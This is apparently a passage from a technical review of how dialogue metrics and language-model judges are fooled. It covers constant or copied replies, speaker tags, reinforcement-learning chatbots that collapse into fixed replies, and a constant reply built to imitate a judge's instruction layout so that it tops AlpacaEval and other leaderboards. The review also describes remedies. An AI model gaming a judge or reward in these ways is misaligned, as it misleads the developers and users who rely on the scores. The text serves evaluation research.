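$$\text{average score} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{c}}^T M \mathbf{k} + \bar{\mathbf{r}}^T N \mathbf{k} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{c}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ are the average context and the average reference, so a constant reply only has to suit the average conversation. Sai and colleagues found that the vectors of 200,000 Twitter replies had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 with their mean. The references therefore share a direction, much like the narrow cone that raises BERTScore's values. A constant reply that fits this direction scores higher in almost every conversation.

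Bad replies scored even higher when they were chosen separately for each conversation. For each one, the researchers searched 470,000 tweets for the reply with the highest ADEM score, and these top scores averaged 3.93. When people rated 250 replies that ADEM had scored highly, their average rating was 1.9.

### Searching for the highest-scoring reply

"Fantastic! how are you?" came from a short list of phrases. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) automated the search for high-scoring replies with reinforcement learning, the technique that two teams in the 2023 contest used to raise their scores. Deriu and colleagues trained Blender, the chatbot that Tack and Piech had compared with real teachers, using the score from the metric under test as the reward. If that metric measured quality well, the chatbot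 should have improved.

They tested six reference-free metrics:

- *USR Ret* estimates whether a reply belongs to its context.
- *USR MLM* measures how well a language model can predict the reply's words when they are hidden one at a time.
- *USR Full* combines USR Ret and USR MLM.
- *MAUDE* learned to tell real replies from corrupted ones.
- *ATT* learned to tell human replies from machine-written ones, in competition with a chatbot that was learning to pass as human.
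- *BLM* is the probability that Blender's own language model gives to the reply.

The conversations came from DailyDialog; Empathetic Dialogues, in which people talk about emotional experiences; and PersonaChat, in which strangers chat while playing assigned characters. For each metric and dataset, the team ran the training ten times and kept the highest-scoring run.

The chatbot never got better at conversation. It nearly always ended up with one of three strategies: giving a fixed reply to everything, repeating parts of the context, or filling a fixed pattern with words from the context. Deriu and colleagues then scored these strategies, along with plain copying of the context, which needs no training. The table gives the results for two of the datasets.

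| Metric | DailyDialog: human | Copied context | Strategy found | PersonaChat: human | Copied context | Strategy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR Ret | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.998 (parrot) | 0.927 | 0.925 | 0.977 (fixed) |
| USR MLM | 0.409 | 0.811 | 0.505 (fixed) | 0.267 | 0.794 | 0.852 (fixed) |
| USR Full | 7.904 | 9.429 | 7.091 (pattern) | 7.512 | 8.933 | 7.542 (parrot) |
| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.985 (fixed) | 0.951 | 0.898 | 0.933 (fixed) |
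| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.435 (fixed) | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | 0.813 (fixed) |
| BLM | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.239 (fixed) | 0.153 | 0.223 | 0.250 (fixed) |

USR Ret and MAUDE have a maximum score of 1.0, and fixed replies came close to it. MAUDE's fixed reply for DailyDialog was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" This reply scored 0.99 in a test conversation about whether a Mr Zhang has had an answer from his boss. On PersonaChat, a fixed reply about loving music averaged 0.977 on USR Ret, whatever the other person had said.

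On some metrics, copying the context worked even better than a fixed reply. On USR MLM, the copied context scored 0.811 for DailyDialog, about twice the human score and well above the fixed reply that the search had found. This is unsurprising because the metric is based on predictability, and hidden words are easy to predict when the same sentence appears a few lines earlier.

Three of the metrics seem to have resisted something, but on inspection the resistance is weak:

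- ATT was the only metric that scored copied text below human replies on all three datasets. But it also gave human replies scores close to zero on two of them, so there was little room to go lower. Its winning fixed reply on PersonaChat was a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words.
- MAUDE scored copied text below human replies on PersonaChat and, by a tiny margin, on Empathetic Dialogues. It also scored the fixed reply on PersonaChat slightly below the human ones. But the trained chatbot, which gave that exact reply only about 70% of the time, had averaged 0.98.
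- USR Full scored the two patterns below human replies. But the researchers had written out these patterns by hand from the chatbot's output. On Empathetic Dialogues the pattern scored 7.24 and human replies 7.61, while the chatbot's own replies had averaged 8.67. Plain copying beat human replies on all three datasets.

Some of the metric scores for human replies look doubtful. On DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, human replies have the same scores as BERT-Rank, one of the chatbots in the study, on five of the six metrics, although crowdworkers rated the two differently. The paper doesn't explain this. The scores for human replies on PersonaChat don't have this problem, and copying still scored three times as high as human replies there on USR MLM, so the main result doesn't depend on the doubtful scores.

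The search also shows only that a terrible high-scoring reply exists. An ordinary chatbot might never produce it unless someone trains it on the metric. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on a single safe strategy, which partly explains why so many runs ended in a fixed reply, but not why the metrics scored those replies so highly.

The usual check, correlation with human ratings, would not have caught any of this. Deriu and colleagues collected human ratings of ordinary replies and found that USR Ret had a Spearman correlation of 0.605 with them on PersonaChat, the highest of any metric on any dataset. The reply about music outscored people on this same metric and dataset.

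In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) examined ordinary replies for features that metrics might be measuring instead of quality. They compared metrics with two measures that ignore the context, a reply's length and its perplexity (how unlikely its words are according to a language model). On TopicalChat, a collection of conversations about eight broad topics, a simple combination of the two agreed with human ratings better than any of the three trained metrics.

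DialogRPT, one of the three, had a correlation of 0.025 with human ratings on DailyDialog and 0.359 with length, so longer replies tended to get higher scores. This is more evidence that shortness alone doesn't explain the high updown score of "Hello", although Durmus and colleagues used the combined score. A correlation with length doesn't prove that a metric relies on length, since longer replies may differ in other ways.

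### Why copying works

Like human_vs_rand and the unreferenced half of RUBER, many relevance metrics, including USR Ret, are trained to distinguish true replies from random ones. This requires no human ratings, but a random reply is usually about a different topic. If the context is about push-ups and one reply mentions exercise while the other mentions a hotel booking, a model can choose correctly by topic alone.

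The mathematics of this task shows why copying is so hard to stop. Suppose a model trains on equal numbers of true and random replies and learns to estimate the probability that a reply is the true one. If it learned perfectly, its score would be:

$$s(c, r) = \frac{p(r \mid c)}{p(r \mid c) + p(r)}$$

Here $p(r \mid c)$ is how often people give reply $r$ in context $c$, and $p(r)$ is how often they give it overall. In one DailyDialog conversation, a patient says they felt fine until an hour ago and then doubled over, and the other speaker asks whether they have exercised recently. The trained chatbot repeated both sentences and scored 0.9986 on USR Ret. People sometimes echo each other, but almost nobody would say those sentences in an unrelated conversation. So $p(r \mid c)$ is small but $p(r)$ is far smaller, and a metric that did this task perfectly would also score the copied reply close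 to 1. A larger network or more data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the copied text does belong to that conversation.

Fixed replies are different because the ratio $p(r \mid c)/p(r)$ averages 1 over all contexts, for the same reason that a constant reply can't have a positive average PMI. Since the curve $x/(x+1)$ bends downwards, a constant reply's average score can't exceed the curve's value at $x = 1$, which is 0.5. The music reply's average of 0.977 therefore suggests that the network had learned the task badly for that kind of text. Few of its training examples can have looked like replies that a search had tuned to raise the score.

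### Training on harder wrong replies

An obvious remedy is to train on wrong replies that share words with the context. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* introduced the DailyDialog++ dataset for this purpose. It has five good replies for each of about 19,000 contexts, and five adversarial replies for 11,429 of those contexts. Annotators wrote each adversarial reply by taking words from the context and using them in a sentence that made no sense as a response. In one conversation, a speaker says they can do 30 push-ups a minute, and an adversarial reply is "Push up the window and look out for a minute".

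The same researchers built DEB, a BERT-based metric pretrained on 727 million context-reply pairs from Reddit. They measured how often DEB and a large version of RUBER correctly classified replies as relevant or irrelevant. Half the replies in each test were relevant, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Metric | Wrong replies in final training | Accuracy, good vs random | Accuracy, good vs adversarial |
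|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | Random | 88.29% | 66.75% |
| DEB | Adversarial | 86.24% | 82.04% |
| DEB | Both | 88.67% | 92.65% |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.35% | 68.94% |
| RUBER-Large | Adversarial | 63.99% | 90.49% |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 79.91% | 86.54% |

Even after training on hundreds of millions of conversations, DEB often accepted irrelevant replies that shared words with the conversation. Adding just 1% of these adversarial replies, about 500, to its training data raised the share it recognised from 45.6% to 70.85%.

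RUBER-Large got much worse at rejecting random replies after training only on adversarial ones. It may have learned the opposite shortcut, that a reply is wrong if it shares words with the context and right otherwise. Training on both random and adversarial replies removes most of that problem.

The 92.65% probably overstates how well DEB would handle other bad replies. The same annotators wrote the adversarial replies for training and testing, following the same instructions, so DEB could learn their style. These replies were also longer than the good ones, averaging 13.8 words against 10.1, which gave DEB another cue unrelated to relevance. The experiments didn't include constant replies or a search like Deriu and colleagues'. Writing adversarial replies by hand for every new kind of conversation is also expensive.

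### Constant outputs in translation and summarization

Metrics for other kinds of text have the same weakness. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, looked for a single sentence that would score well as the output for an entire test set. They mostly studied image and video captions, but also included DailyDialog, where they chose "Where do you want to go?" from 87,000 training sentences because it had the highest BLEU on the test set. On METEOR, a word-matching metric from translation that also accepts synonyms, it scored 10.9, higher than one trained chatbot (9.7) and lower than another (11.1). On BLEU it scored 3.8, lower than both chatbots (4.5 and 6.2). A sentence chosen without looking at the test set would probably score lower.

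*Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring* (Mu and Lim, 2022) reports that a single full stop gets about 0.892 from BERTScore on its default settings when compared with natural sentences. The best of six summarization systems scored 0.8885 on news articles. The two figures come from different texts, so the ranking is uncertain, but a full stop should score far below a real summary. Like "Hello", it can score well from one good match, such as a full stop in the reference. ROUGE and METEOR gave it zero in the paper's example.

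Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found a constant output that scores well even in translation, which leaves less room for fixed outputs than conversation does. They optimized translation systems for BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings to compare a translation with a reference. Their English-to-German system began producing hotel reviews. Two almost identical reviews, praising the location and the helpful staff, made up more than a third of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave one of them 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". The translation system's training data contained many hotel reviews, and Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias.

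The same training didn't cause a collapse with BERTScore or with COMET, a trained metric that compares a translation with both the source and the reference. But this kind of training can only exploit outputs to which the translation system already assigns a fairly high probability. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, searched more widely and found a meaningless string in several scripts that averaged 79.1 on COMET for English-to-Japanese translation. M2M100, a fairly weak translation model, averaged 71.4. The researchers had tuned the string on the previous year's test set, so its score comes from sentences not used in the search. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026) reports a similar result for image captions.

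Copied text can also score well. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), the untranslated source text scored 0.126 on COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference, while the proper translation scored 0.114. COMET-QE's encoder handles many languages, and the metric doesn't check that the output is in the right one. The paper suggests that organisers compare each submission with its source and reject copies. This is simple in translation but harder in language-teaching dialogue, where a good teacher often repeats a student's sentence to correct it.

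## Do language-model judges resist the same tricks?

A language-model judge reads the conversation and the reply before rating it, so it should give low ratings to a program that always answers "Hello". Vasselli and Watanabe tested this in 2024 by scoring the same spoiled replies with DialogRPT, the trained metric UniEval, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A 2025 follow-up by Vasselli and colleagues added more judges and a second collection of conversations.

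### Four ways to spoil a reply

Both papers use 100 conversations from DailyDialog, each with a human reply that serves as the reference. For each conversation, a script produces about twenty spoiled replies of four kinds:

- *Speaker tags* put "teacher:", "agent:" or "user:" in front of the reference reply.
- *Constant replies* include "Hello", "I don't know" and several phrases from the earlier tests of ADEM, such as "fantastic! how are you?"
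- *Ungrammatical replies* are damaged versions of the reference, for instance without punctuation, with the words shuffled or reversed, or with only the nouns left.
- *Repeated context* copies the previous turn, either as the whole reply or in front of the reference.

The follow-up also uses 60 conversations from Topical-Chat, in which people work supplied facts into what they say. For these, it adds one more spoiled reply, which just recites the fact.

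UniEval is a model of about 800 million parameters that answers yes/no questions about a reply, such as whether it is coherent. It was trained on synthetic data based on Topical-Chat, so the researchers had to adapt it to DailyDialog, which has no supplied facts. They dropped or rewrote some questions and changed the weights, which raised its Kendall correlation with human ratings from 0.198 to 0.347. However, the researchers measured the improvement on the same 100 conversations, so the higher figure is probably slightly too high.

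The GPT judges received the conversation, one reply and a set of instructions. They rated the reply from 1 to 5 for content, grammar, relevance and overall quality, and the score was the average of the four ratings.

For each kind of spoiled reply, the attack success rate is the share of the $N$ conversations in which the spoiled reply $a_i$ scores at least as high as the reference $r_i$:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of conversations with } s(c_i, a_i) \ge s(c_i, r_i)}{N}$$

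Vasselli and Watanabe count a tie as a success because a system choosing between the two replies by score might pick the spoiled one.

The text of the 2025 paper reverses the definition, making the rate the share of cases in which the reference wins, so 1 would mean perfect robustness. Its tables can't use that definition, because the lowest values in them count as the best. They also repeat the 2024 figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, except for one cell with 0.3 instead of 0.03, which looks like a misprint. The 2024 definition, which includes ties, almost certainly applies to the numbers in both papers.

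### The results on DailyDialog

The table gives attack success rates in percent, so lower is better. The GPT-4o column comes from the 2025 paper, which did not test "Cucumber".

| Spoiled reply | DialogRPT | UniEval | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "teacher:" + reference | 99 | 7 | 38 | 17 | 1 |
| "agent:" + reference | 99 | 8 | 55 | 67 | 42 |
| "user:" + reference | 100 | 7 | 75 | 67 | 39 |
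| "Hello" | 16 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| "Cucumber" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| "I don't know, what do you think?" | 43 | 14 | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 49 | 12 | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 23 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| No punctuation | 38 | 12 | 48 | 32 | 19 |
| Words shuffled | 80 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Words reversed | 15 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Previous turn | 19 | 67 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
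| Previous turn + reference | 66 | 85 | 78 | 8 | 11 |

Each percentage point is one conversation, and a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

The GPT-4 judges resisted constant replies well. "Fantastic! how are you?", which had beaten most human replies on ADEM, succeeded only 3% of the time with GPT-4. GPT-4's overall scores also correlated best with human ratings (Spearman 0.703, compared with 0.637 for GPT-3.5 and 0.491 for the adapted UniEval). DialogRPT's correlation was indistinguishable from zero (−0.024), though its relevance score reached 0.233.

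DialogRPT's 16% for "Hello" doesn't necessarily conflict with "Hello" ranking first on updown in the Montevideo experiment. Vasselli and Watanabe used the combined score, on which "Hello" also did badly in Montevideo because of its low relevance. "Hello" also competed with human replies here, but with chatbots in Montevideo. Neither Vasselli paper reports updown separately, so "Hello" may well have had a high updown score on DailyDialog too.

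The 16% might not apply to the language lessons either. DialogRPT scored the real teachers below most of the chatbots in the contest, so "Hello" could beat the teachers more often than it beat the speakers in DailyDialog.

Testing only "Hello" and "Cucumber" would also make DialogRPT look more robust than it is. DialogRPT scored "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" at least as high as the human reply in about half the conversations. That reply is less absurd than "Cucumber", because people can ask for a repetition at almost any point, but a program that always gave it would be useless.

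Shuffling the words fooled DialogRPT 80% of the time, but reversing them fooled it only 15% of the time. The 2025 paper doesn't explain the difference. In the one example it prints, the shuffled reply still ends with its full stop, while the reversed reply begins with it. DialogRPT computes its scores from the vector of the last token, so the position of the full stop might affect the score a lot. This is a guess, and it would not explain why shuffled replies beat the originals.

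### When a tie is the right answer

Counting ties as successful attacks may explain much of why speaker tags look like the GPT judges' worst weakness, with success rates of up to 75%. A judge that ignored speaker tags would give the tagged reply and the reference the same score every time, so its attack success rate would be 100%. DialogRPT has nearly the same rate as the GPT judges, but its scores are long decimals that hardly ever tie, so the tag must have actually raised them, as it did in the 2023 contest.

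Whether a tie is a mistake depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* distinguishes edits that preserve the construct from edits that change it, and the same edit can be either kind. For example, making a text more formal shouldn't affect a judgement of its accuracy but should affect a judgement of its tone. Adding "agent:" to a reply doesn't change its content but makes it less natural. Vasselli and colleagues expected the tags to lower naturalness ratings, but found no strong effect for most judges. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 sometimes wrongly gave the tagged reply a higher rating for content.

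Counting every tie as a full success is harsh, even for a system that chooses between replies by score, because if the system broke ties at random, it would pick the spoiled reply only half the time.

Newer versions of a model weren't always more robust. The success rate of "user:" against GPT-4 rose from 67% in the November 2023 version to 86% in the January 2024 version, then fell to 39% in GPT-4o.

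### Scores that rarely tie

The 2025 paper tests a way of avoiding ties. Before a language model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the tokens "1" to "5". *Direct scoring* uses the rating that the model writes. *Weighted scoring* uses the average of the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$S = \sum_{v=1}^{5} v \cdot P(v)$$

Suppose a judge gives the reference reply a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives the tagged reply 75% and 25%. If it always writes the likelier rating, both replies get a 4. If the ratings are instead averaged by probability, the reference reply scores higher, 4.40 to 4.25.

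The table compares the two methods by their Kendall correlations with overall human ratings and by their average attack success rates over the four categories. DD is DailyDialog and TC is Topical-Chat.

| Judge | Correlation, DD | Correlation, TC | Attack success, DD | Attack success, TC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.562 | 0.616 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.526 | 0.590 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
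| GPT-3.5, direct | 0.508 | 0.473 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.488 | 0.474 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Mixtral, direct | 0.514 | 0.440 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Mixtral, weighted | 0.488 | 0.452 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2, direct | 0.418 | 0.445 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2, weighted | 0.393 | 0.460 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| UniEval | 0.349 | 0.487 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

Someone choosing between the GPT-4o versions by correlation with human ratings would pick direct scoring, although its attack success rate on DailyDialog was about three times the other version's. Vasselli and colleagues write that direct scoring consistently correlated slightly better with human ratings on both datasets. That is true of all four judges on DailyDialog but only of GPT-4o on Topical-Chat.

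Nearly all of GPT-4o's improvement on DailyDialog comes from speaker tags, whose success rate fell from 0.27 to 0.03 with weighted scoring. Weighted scores rarely tie, so GPT-4o did rate the tagged replies lower, but by margins too small to show up in whole numbers. With weighted scoring, the success rate for tags was still 0.19 for Mixtral and 0.18 for Llama 2. For these two models, the tag seems to have raised the score in nearly a fifth of cases, which is a real fault rather than an effect of counting ties as successes.

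Ties are common with other judges too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve judges on pairs of replies where GPT-4 had preferred one. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judges gave both replies the same rating in 43–69% of pairs. A scale of 1 to 10 reduced this to 23–48%. The ratings also varied from run to run, and even the steadiest judges gave their most frequent rating only 70–80% of the time.

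Weighted scores raised the judges' average accuracy on such comparisons by up to five percentage points. The method failed completely with Prometheus, a model trained specially for judging, because Prometheus didn't follow the new instructions. Weighted scoring also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Vasselli and Watanabe avoided weighted scoring in 2024 because they expected OpenAI to withdraw that access.

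### Copying the previous turn

UniEval and direct Mixtral had the same average attack success rate on DailyDialog, 0.23. Mixtral was vulnerable to both speaker tags and repeated context, while UniEval's average came almost entirely from repeated context, which had a success rate of 0.76. On Topical-Chat, repeated context had a success rate of only 0.04 against UniEval.

Vasselli and colleagues suggest that longer replies make copying easier to detect, and human replies average 22.9 tokens in Topical-Chat but 7.8 in DailyDialog. UniEval also had other advantages on Topical-Chat, where it used its original questions and judged the kind of conversation it was trained on. Those advantages can't fully explain the difference, because Mixtral's rate also fell, from 0.43 to 0.09 with direct scoring. A test on Topical-Chat alone would have missed UniEval's main weakness.

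GPT-3.5 often rated a copy of the previous turn as highly as the human reply, but GPT-4 almost never did. Putting the previous turn in front of the human reply worked somewhat better than the copy alone with every judge in the first table. The combined reply still contains a good answer, so giving it a high score is less of a mistake.

### Constant replies on leaderboards

The newest judge in either Vasselli paper is a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now old. The constant replies in both papers were ordinary phrases, not designed to fool a language model. Other researchers have deliberately tried to do so.

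Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered constant replies in three automatic chatbot leaderboards. On one, AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's, and the chatbot's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The judge was the same version of GPT-4 that Vasselli and Watanabe used.

Plain constant replies won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers tried "Pick me!" and several texts written to advertise their own accuracy and clarity. The result is consistent with GPT-4's 1% for "Hello".

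They then wrote a constant reply that imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, so that the judge mistook part of the reply for the material it was supposed to compare. An automatic search added a prefix that made the trick work better. The results put a program that ignores every question level with or above the best real chatbots:

| Leaderboard | Constant reply | Best verified chatbot |
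|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The search used other instructions than the leaderboards' own, so keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented it.

AlpacaEval adjusts win rates for length, a construct-irrelevant feature, because judges tend to prefer long answers. The constant reply was short, and the adjustment increased its unearned advantage, raising its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

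This was an attack on the judge's instructions, and it worked by making GPT-4 mistake which text it was judging. BERTScore and DialogRPT, by contrast, gave high scores to "Hello", which nobody had designed to exploit them. An honest developer is unlikely to produce a reply like the one that fooled GPT-4 by accident, but a dishonest one could do so deliberately, and Zheng and colleagues found that two simple defences didn't stop it. The first was to keep the exact wording of the judge's instructions secret and publish only paraphrases. With the small model Llama 3 8B as the judge, a reply developed on the paraphrases still won 92.1% of comparisons under the real instructions. The second was a filter that rejects improbable text, which didn't consistently catch the cheating replies.

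A more capable judge can be easier to fool. Before the automatic search, the handwritten reply won 76.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge but only 2.9% with Llama 3 8B, possibly because the smaller model is worse at following instructions, including misleading ones. The search then raised the win rate with Llama as the judge to 95.4%.

### Approval for a colon

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reply with almost no text can fool a judge. The judges get a question, the correct answer and a reply, and output "yes" or "no" for whether the reply is correct. The researchers submitted ten replies that contained no answer to questions in mathematics and other subjects, so every "yes" was a false positive. Four of the replies were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the rest were openers such as "Solution" with nothing after them.

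The table shows the false-positive rates of six judges, along with how well each agreed with people on 500 ordinary replies. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Average false positives | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
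| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Omni-Judge | 0.81 | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people more closely than the smaller Qwen2.5 model did, but it approved empty replies five times as often. Measuring its agreement with people did not reveal this problem, because the ordinary replies used for that measurement were a model's attempts to answer the questions.

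The rates also depended heavily on the subject. Claude 4 Sonnet never approved a blank space on one set of general questions, but approved it 57.7% of the time on a set of high-school mathematics problems. Its overall average was 12.4%, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower 1% success rate for "Hello" with GPT-4o. Vasselli and colleagues tested whether "Hello" scored at least as high as a human reply. A judge could give "Hello" 3 out of 5 every time, and the success rate would still be near zero as long as the judge gave human replies a 4. The yes/no test measures whether a judge approves of an empty reply without a better one to compare it with. It also uses questions with a correct answer, so its rates can't be assumed to apply to open conversation.

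Removing the question from the judge's instructions cut Qwen2.5 72B's average false positive rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. The change may help because a judge that sees both the question and the correct answer partly checks whether those two fit together, and neglects the reply. This remedy is of little use for dialogue, because a judge that doesn't see the conversation can't tell whether a reply fits it.

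Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts was unreliable. It reduced the average for Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5 7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The most successful remedy was further training. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each one off after the first sentence, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples to train Master-RM, the last judge in the table. None of the ten test replies appeared in the added data, so Master-RM had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. But the fragments and the test replies are similar in kind, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) warn in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that researchers have tested most such remedies against only one kind of error.

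Scorers that follow fixed rules can have the same fault. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such scorer for data-collection tasks. It gave 0.648 out of 1 to an empty data file with tidy paperwork, and 0.987 to both invented and correct records.

### Training against a judge

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem by accident while training a model with a judge's approval as the reward. The model began to write only openers, and by the end, according to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of its outputs were the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi also describe another experiment in which five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies. Deriu and colleagues' chatbot had similarly learned fixed replies from older metrics.

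The survey concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one of its examples, a model trained on mathematics with randomly wrong rewards for 40% of the questions still solved 72.0% of test problems, compared with 75.9% after training on correct rewards. In an experiment on arithmetic, a checker that always accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A model can learn to exploit a consistent error like this one, but not a random one. For the same reason, a constant reply that reliably fools a judge is more dangerous than a larger number of scattered misjudgements.

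Combining several judges may help less than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The survey cites a finding that the votes of nine leading models were worth about as much as two independent votes.

The same thing can happen with conversation. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model on DailyDialog to predict what a person would say next. A judge scored each reply on how similar it was to the human reply and whether it included the same information, with a maximum total of 2. During training the score rose to about 1.4, or 1.8 when the model could reason before answering.

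Two people then compared 100 replies with the real human ones without knowing which was which. The model's replies won 36.5% of these comparisons before it was trained against the judge and none afterward. The trained model wrote long, over-friendly replies full of needless agreement rather than a short stock phrase like "Hello", presumably because a long reply is more likely to include whatever the human had said. The judge had only 3 billion parameters, so a stronger one might have taken longer to exploit. Training the model simply to imitate the human replies raised its win rate to 47.25%.

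### Labels, duplicates and missed differences

The closest parallel to speaker tags in more recent work is the labels tested in *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, 2025), where GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of replies labelled by source or age. Both judges favoured replies labelled as new over those labelled as old. They also favoured replies attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, and a person over a language model. In their written explanations, the judges almost never mentioned the labels and instead justified their choices by the content, so the explanations would not have exposed the bias.

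Another test gives a judge two identical replies, so the only correct verdict is a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found that Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie for all 40 pairs of ordinary replies. But it chose a winner all 40 times when both replies were empty, and all 40 times when both contained only spaces. Each of these last two results comes from repeating a single prompt, so they show that the failure is consistent but not how widespread it is. A contest could avoid this failure by rejecting blank entries before judging.

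A judge can pass the duplicate test by declaring too many ties. Qwen2.5 32B never chose between duplicates under either neutral or strict instructions, but it picked the better of two different replies 82% of the time with neutral instructions and only 59% of the time with strict ones.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* measures whether judges ignore irrelevant edits and whether they respond to relevant ones. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. When an edit changed only the style of a claim, they kept the same verdict about 95% of the time. When an edit changed how far the claim went, for instance by removing a hedge, they changed their verdict only 32% of the time. Judges like these would do very well on a test made up entirely of irrelevant edits, but so would a program that gives every reply the same score.

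*SIT-Eval* (2026), a method for evaluating chatbot tutors, therefore tests whether its judge can distinguish correct tutoring from incorrect on dialogues with known outcomes before using it.

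## How to validate a dialogue metric

Researchers usually validate a dialogue metric by checking how well its scores correlate with human ratings. In Deriu and colleagues' study, USR Ret had the highest correlation of any metric on any dataset, yet a fixed reply about music scored higher on USR Ret than people did. Both results can be true because a correlation reflects only the replies in the sample.

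### What a correlation leaves out

Suppose a metric agrees perfectly with human ratings, except that it adds 0.35 to the score of any reply with a speaker tag. The table gives its scores for five invented replies.

| Reply | Human rating | Score, no tags | Score, all tagged | Score, only A and B tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
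| D | 4 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| E | 5 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

Without tags, the metric ranks the replies as people do. Tagging every reply raises every score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. The fault appears only when some replies have tags and others don't. Reply B, the second worst, then gets the highest score.

A rare feature is almost as hard to detect as an absent one. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the replies have a tag, regardless of their quality, and the tag adds $b$ standard deviations to an otherwise perfect score. The ordinary correlation with human ratings is then:

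$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + b^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

For a very large bonus of $b = 2$, the correlation is 0.71 if half the replies have tags. If only 1% do, it is 0.98, which is too high to suggest a fault.

People in these studies mostly rate replies from ordinary chatbots. Some of the older chatbots probably gave stock answers fairly often, but few would have put "teacher:" in front of a reply or copied the previous turn in full. The ratings therefore contain almost no information about how a metric treats prefixed or copied replies.

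Mehri and colleagues warned in 2022 that correlation with human ratings might lead researchers to prefer the wrong metric, mainly because those ratings are unreliable, but noted that nobody had yet shown this. Two methods of scoring with GPT-4o have since provided something close to an example, because the method that agreed better with people was also easier to fool with speaker tags.

### The same metrics on ten datasets

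Correlations also vary a lot between samples of ordinary replies. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, tested 23 metrics on ten sets of rated conversations. The table gives the Spearman correlations for BERTScore and DialogRPT on the nine sets with ratings of single replies. Values marked "n.s." are not significantly different from zero, and BERTScore has no value for sets without reference replies.

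| Conversations | Who wrote the rated replies | BERTScore | DialogRPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | Simple chatbots | 0.325 | 0.105 (n.s.) |
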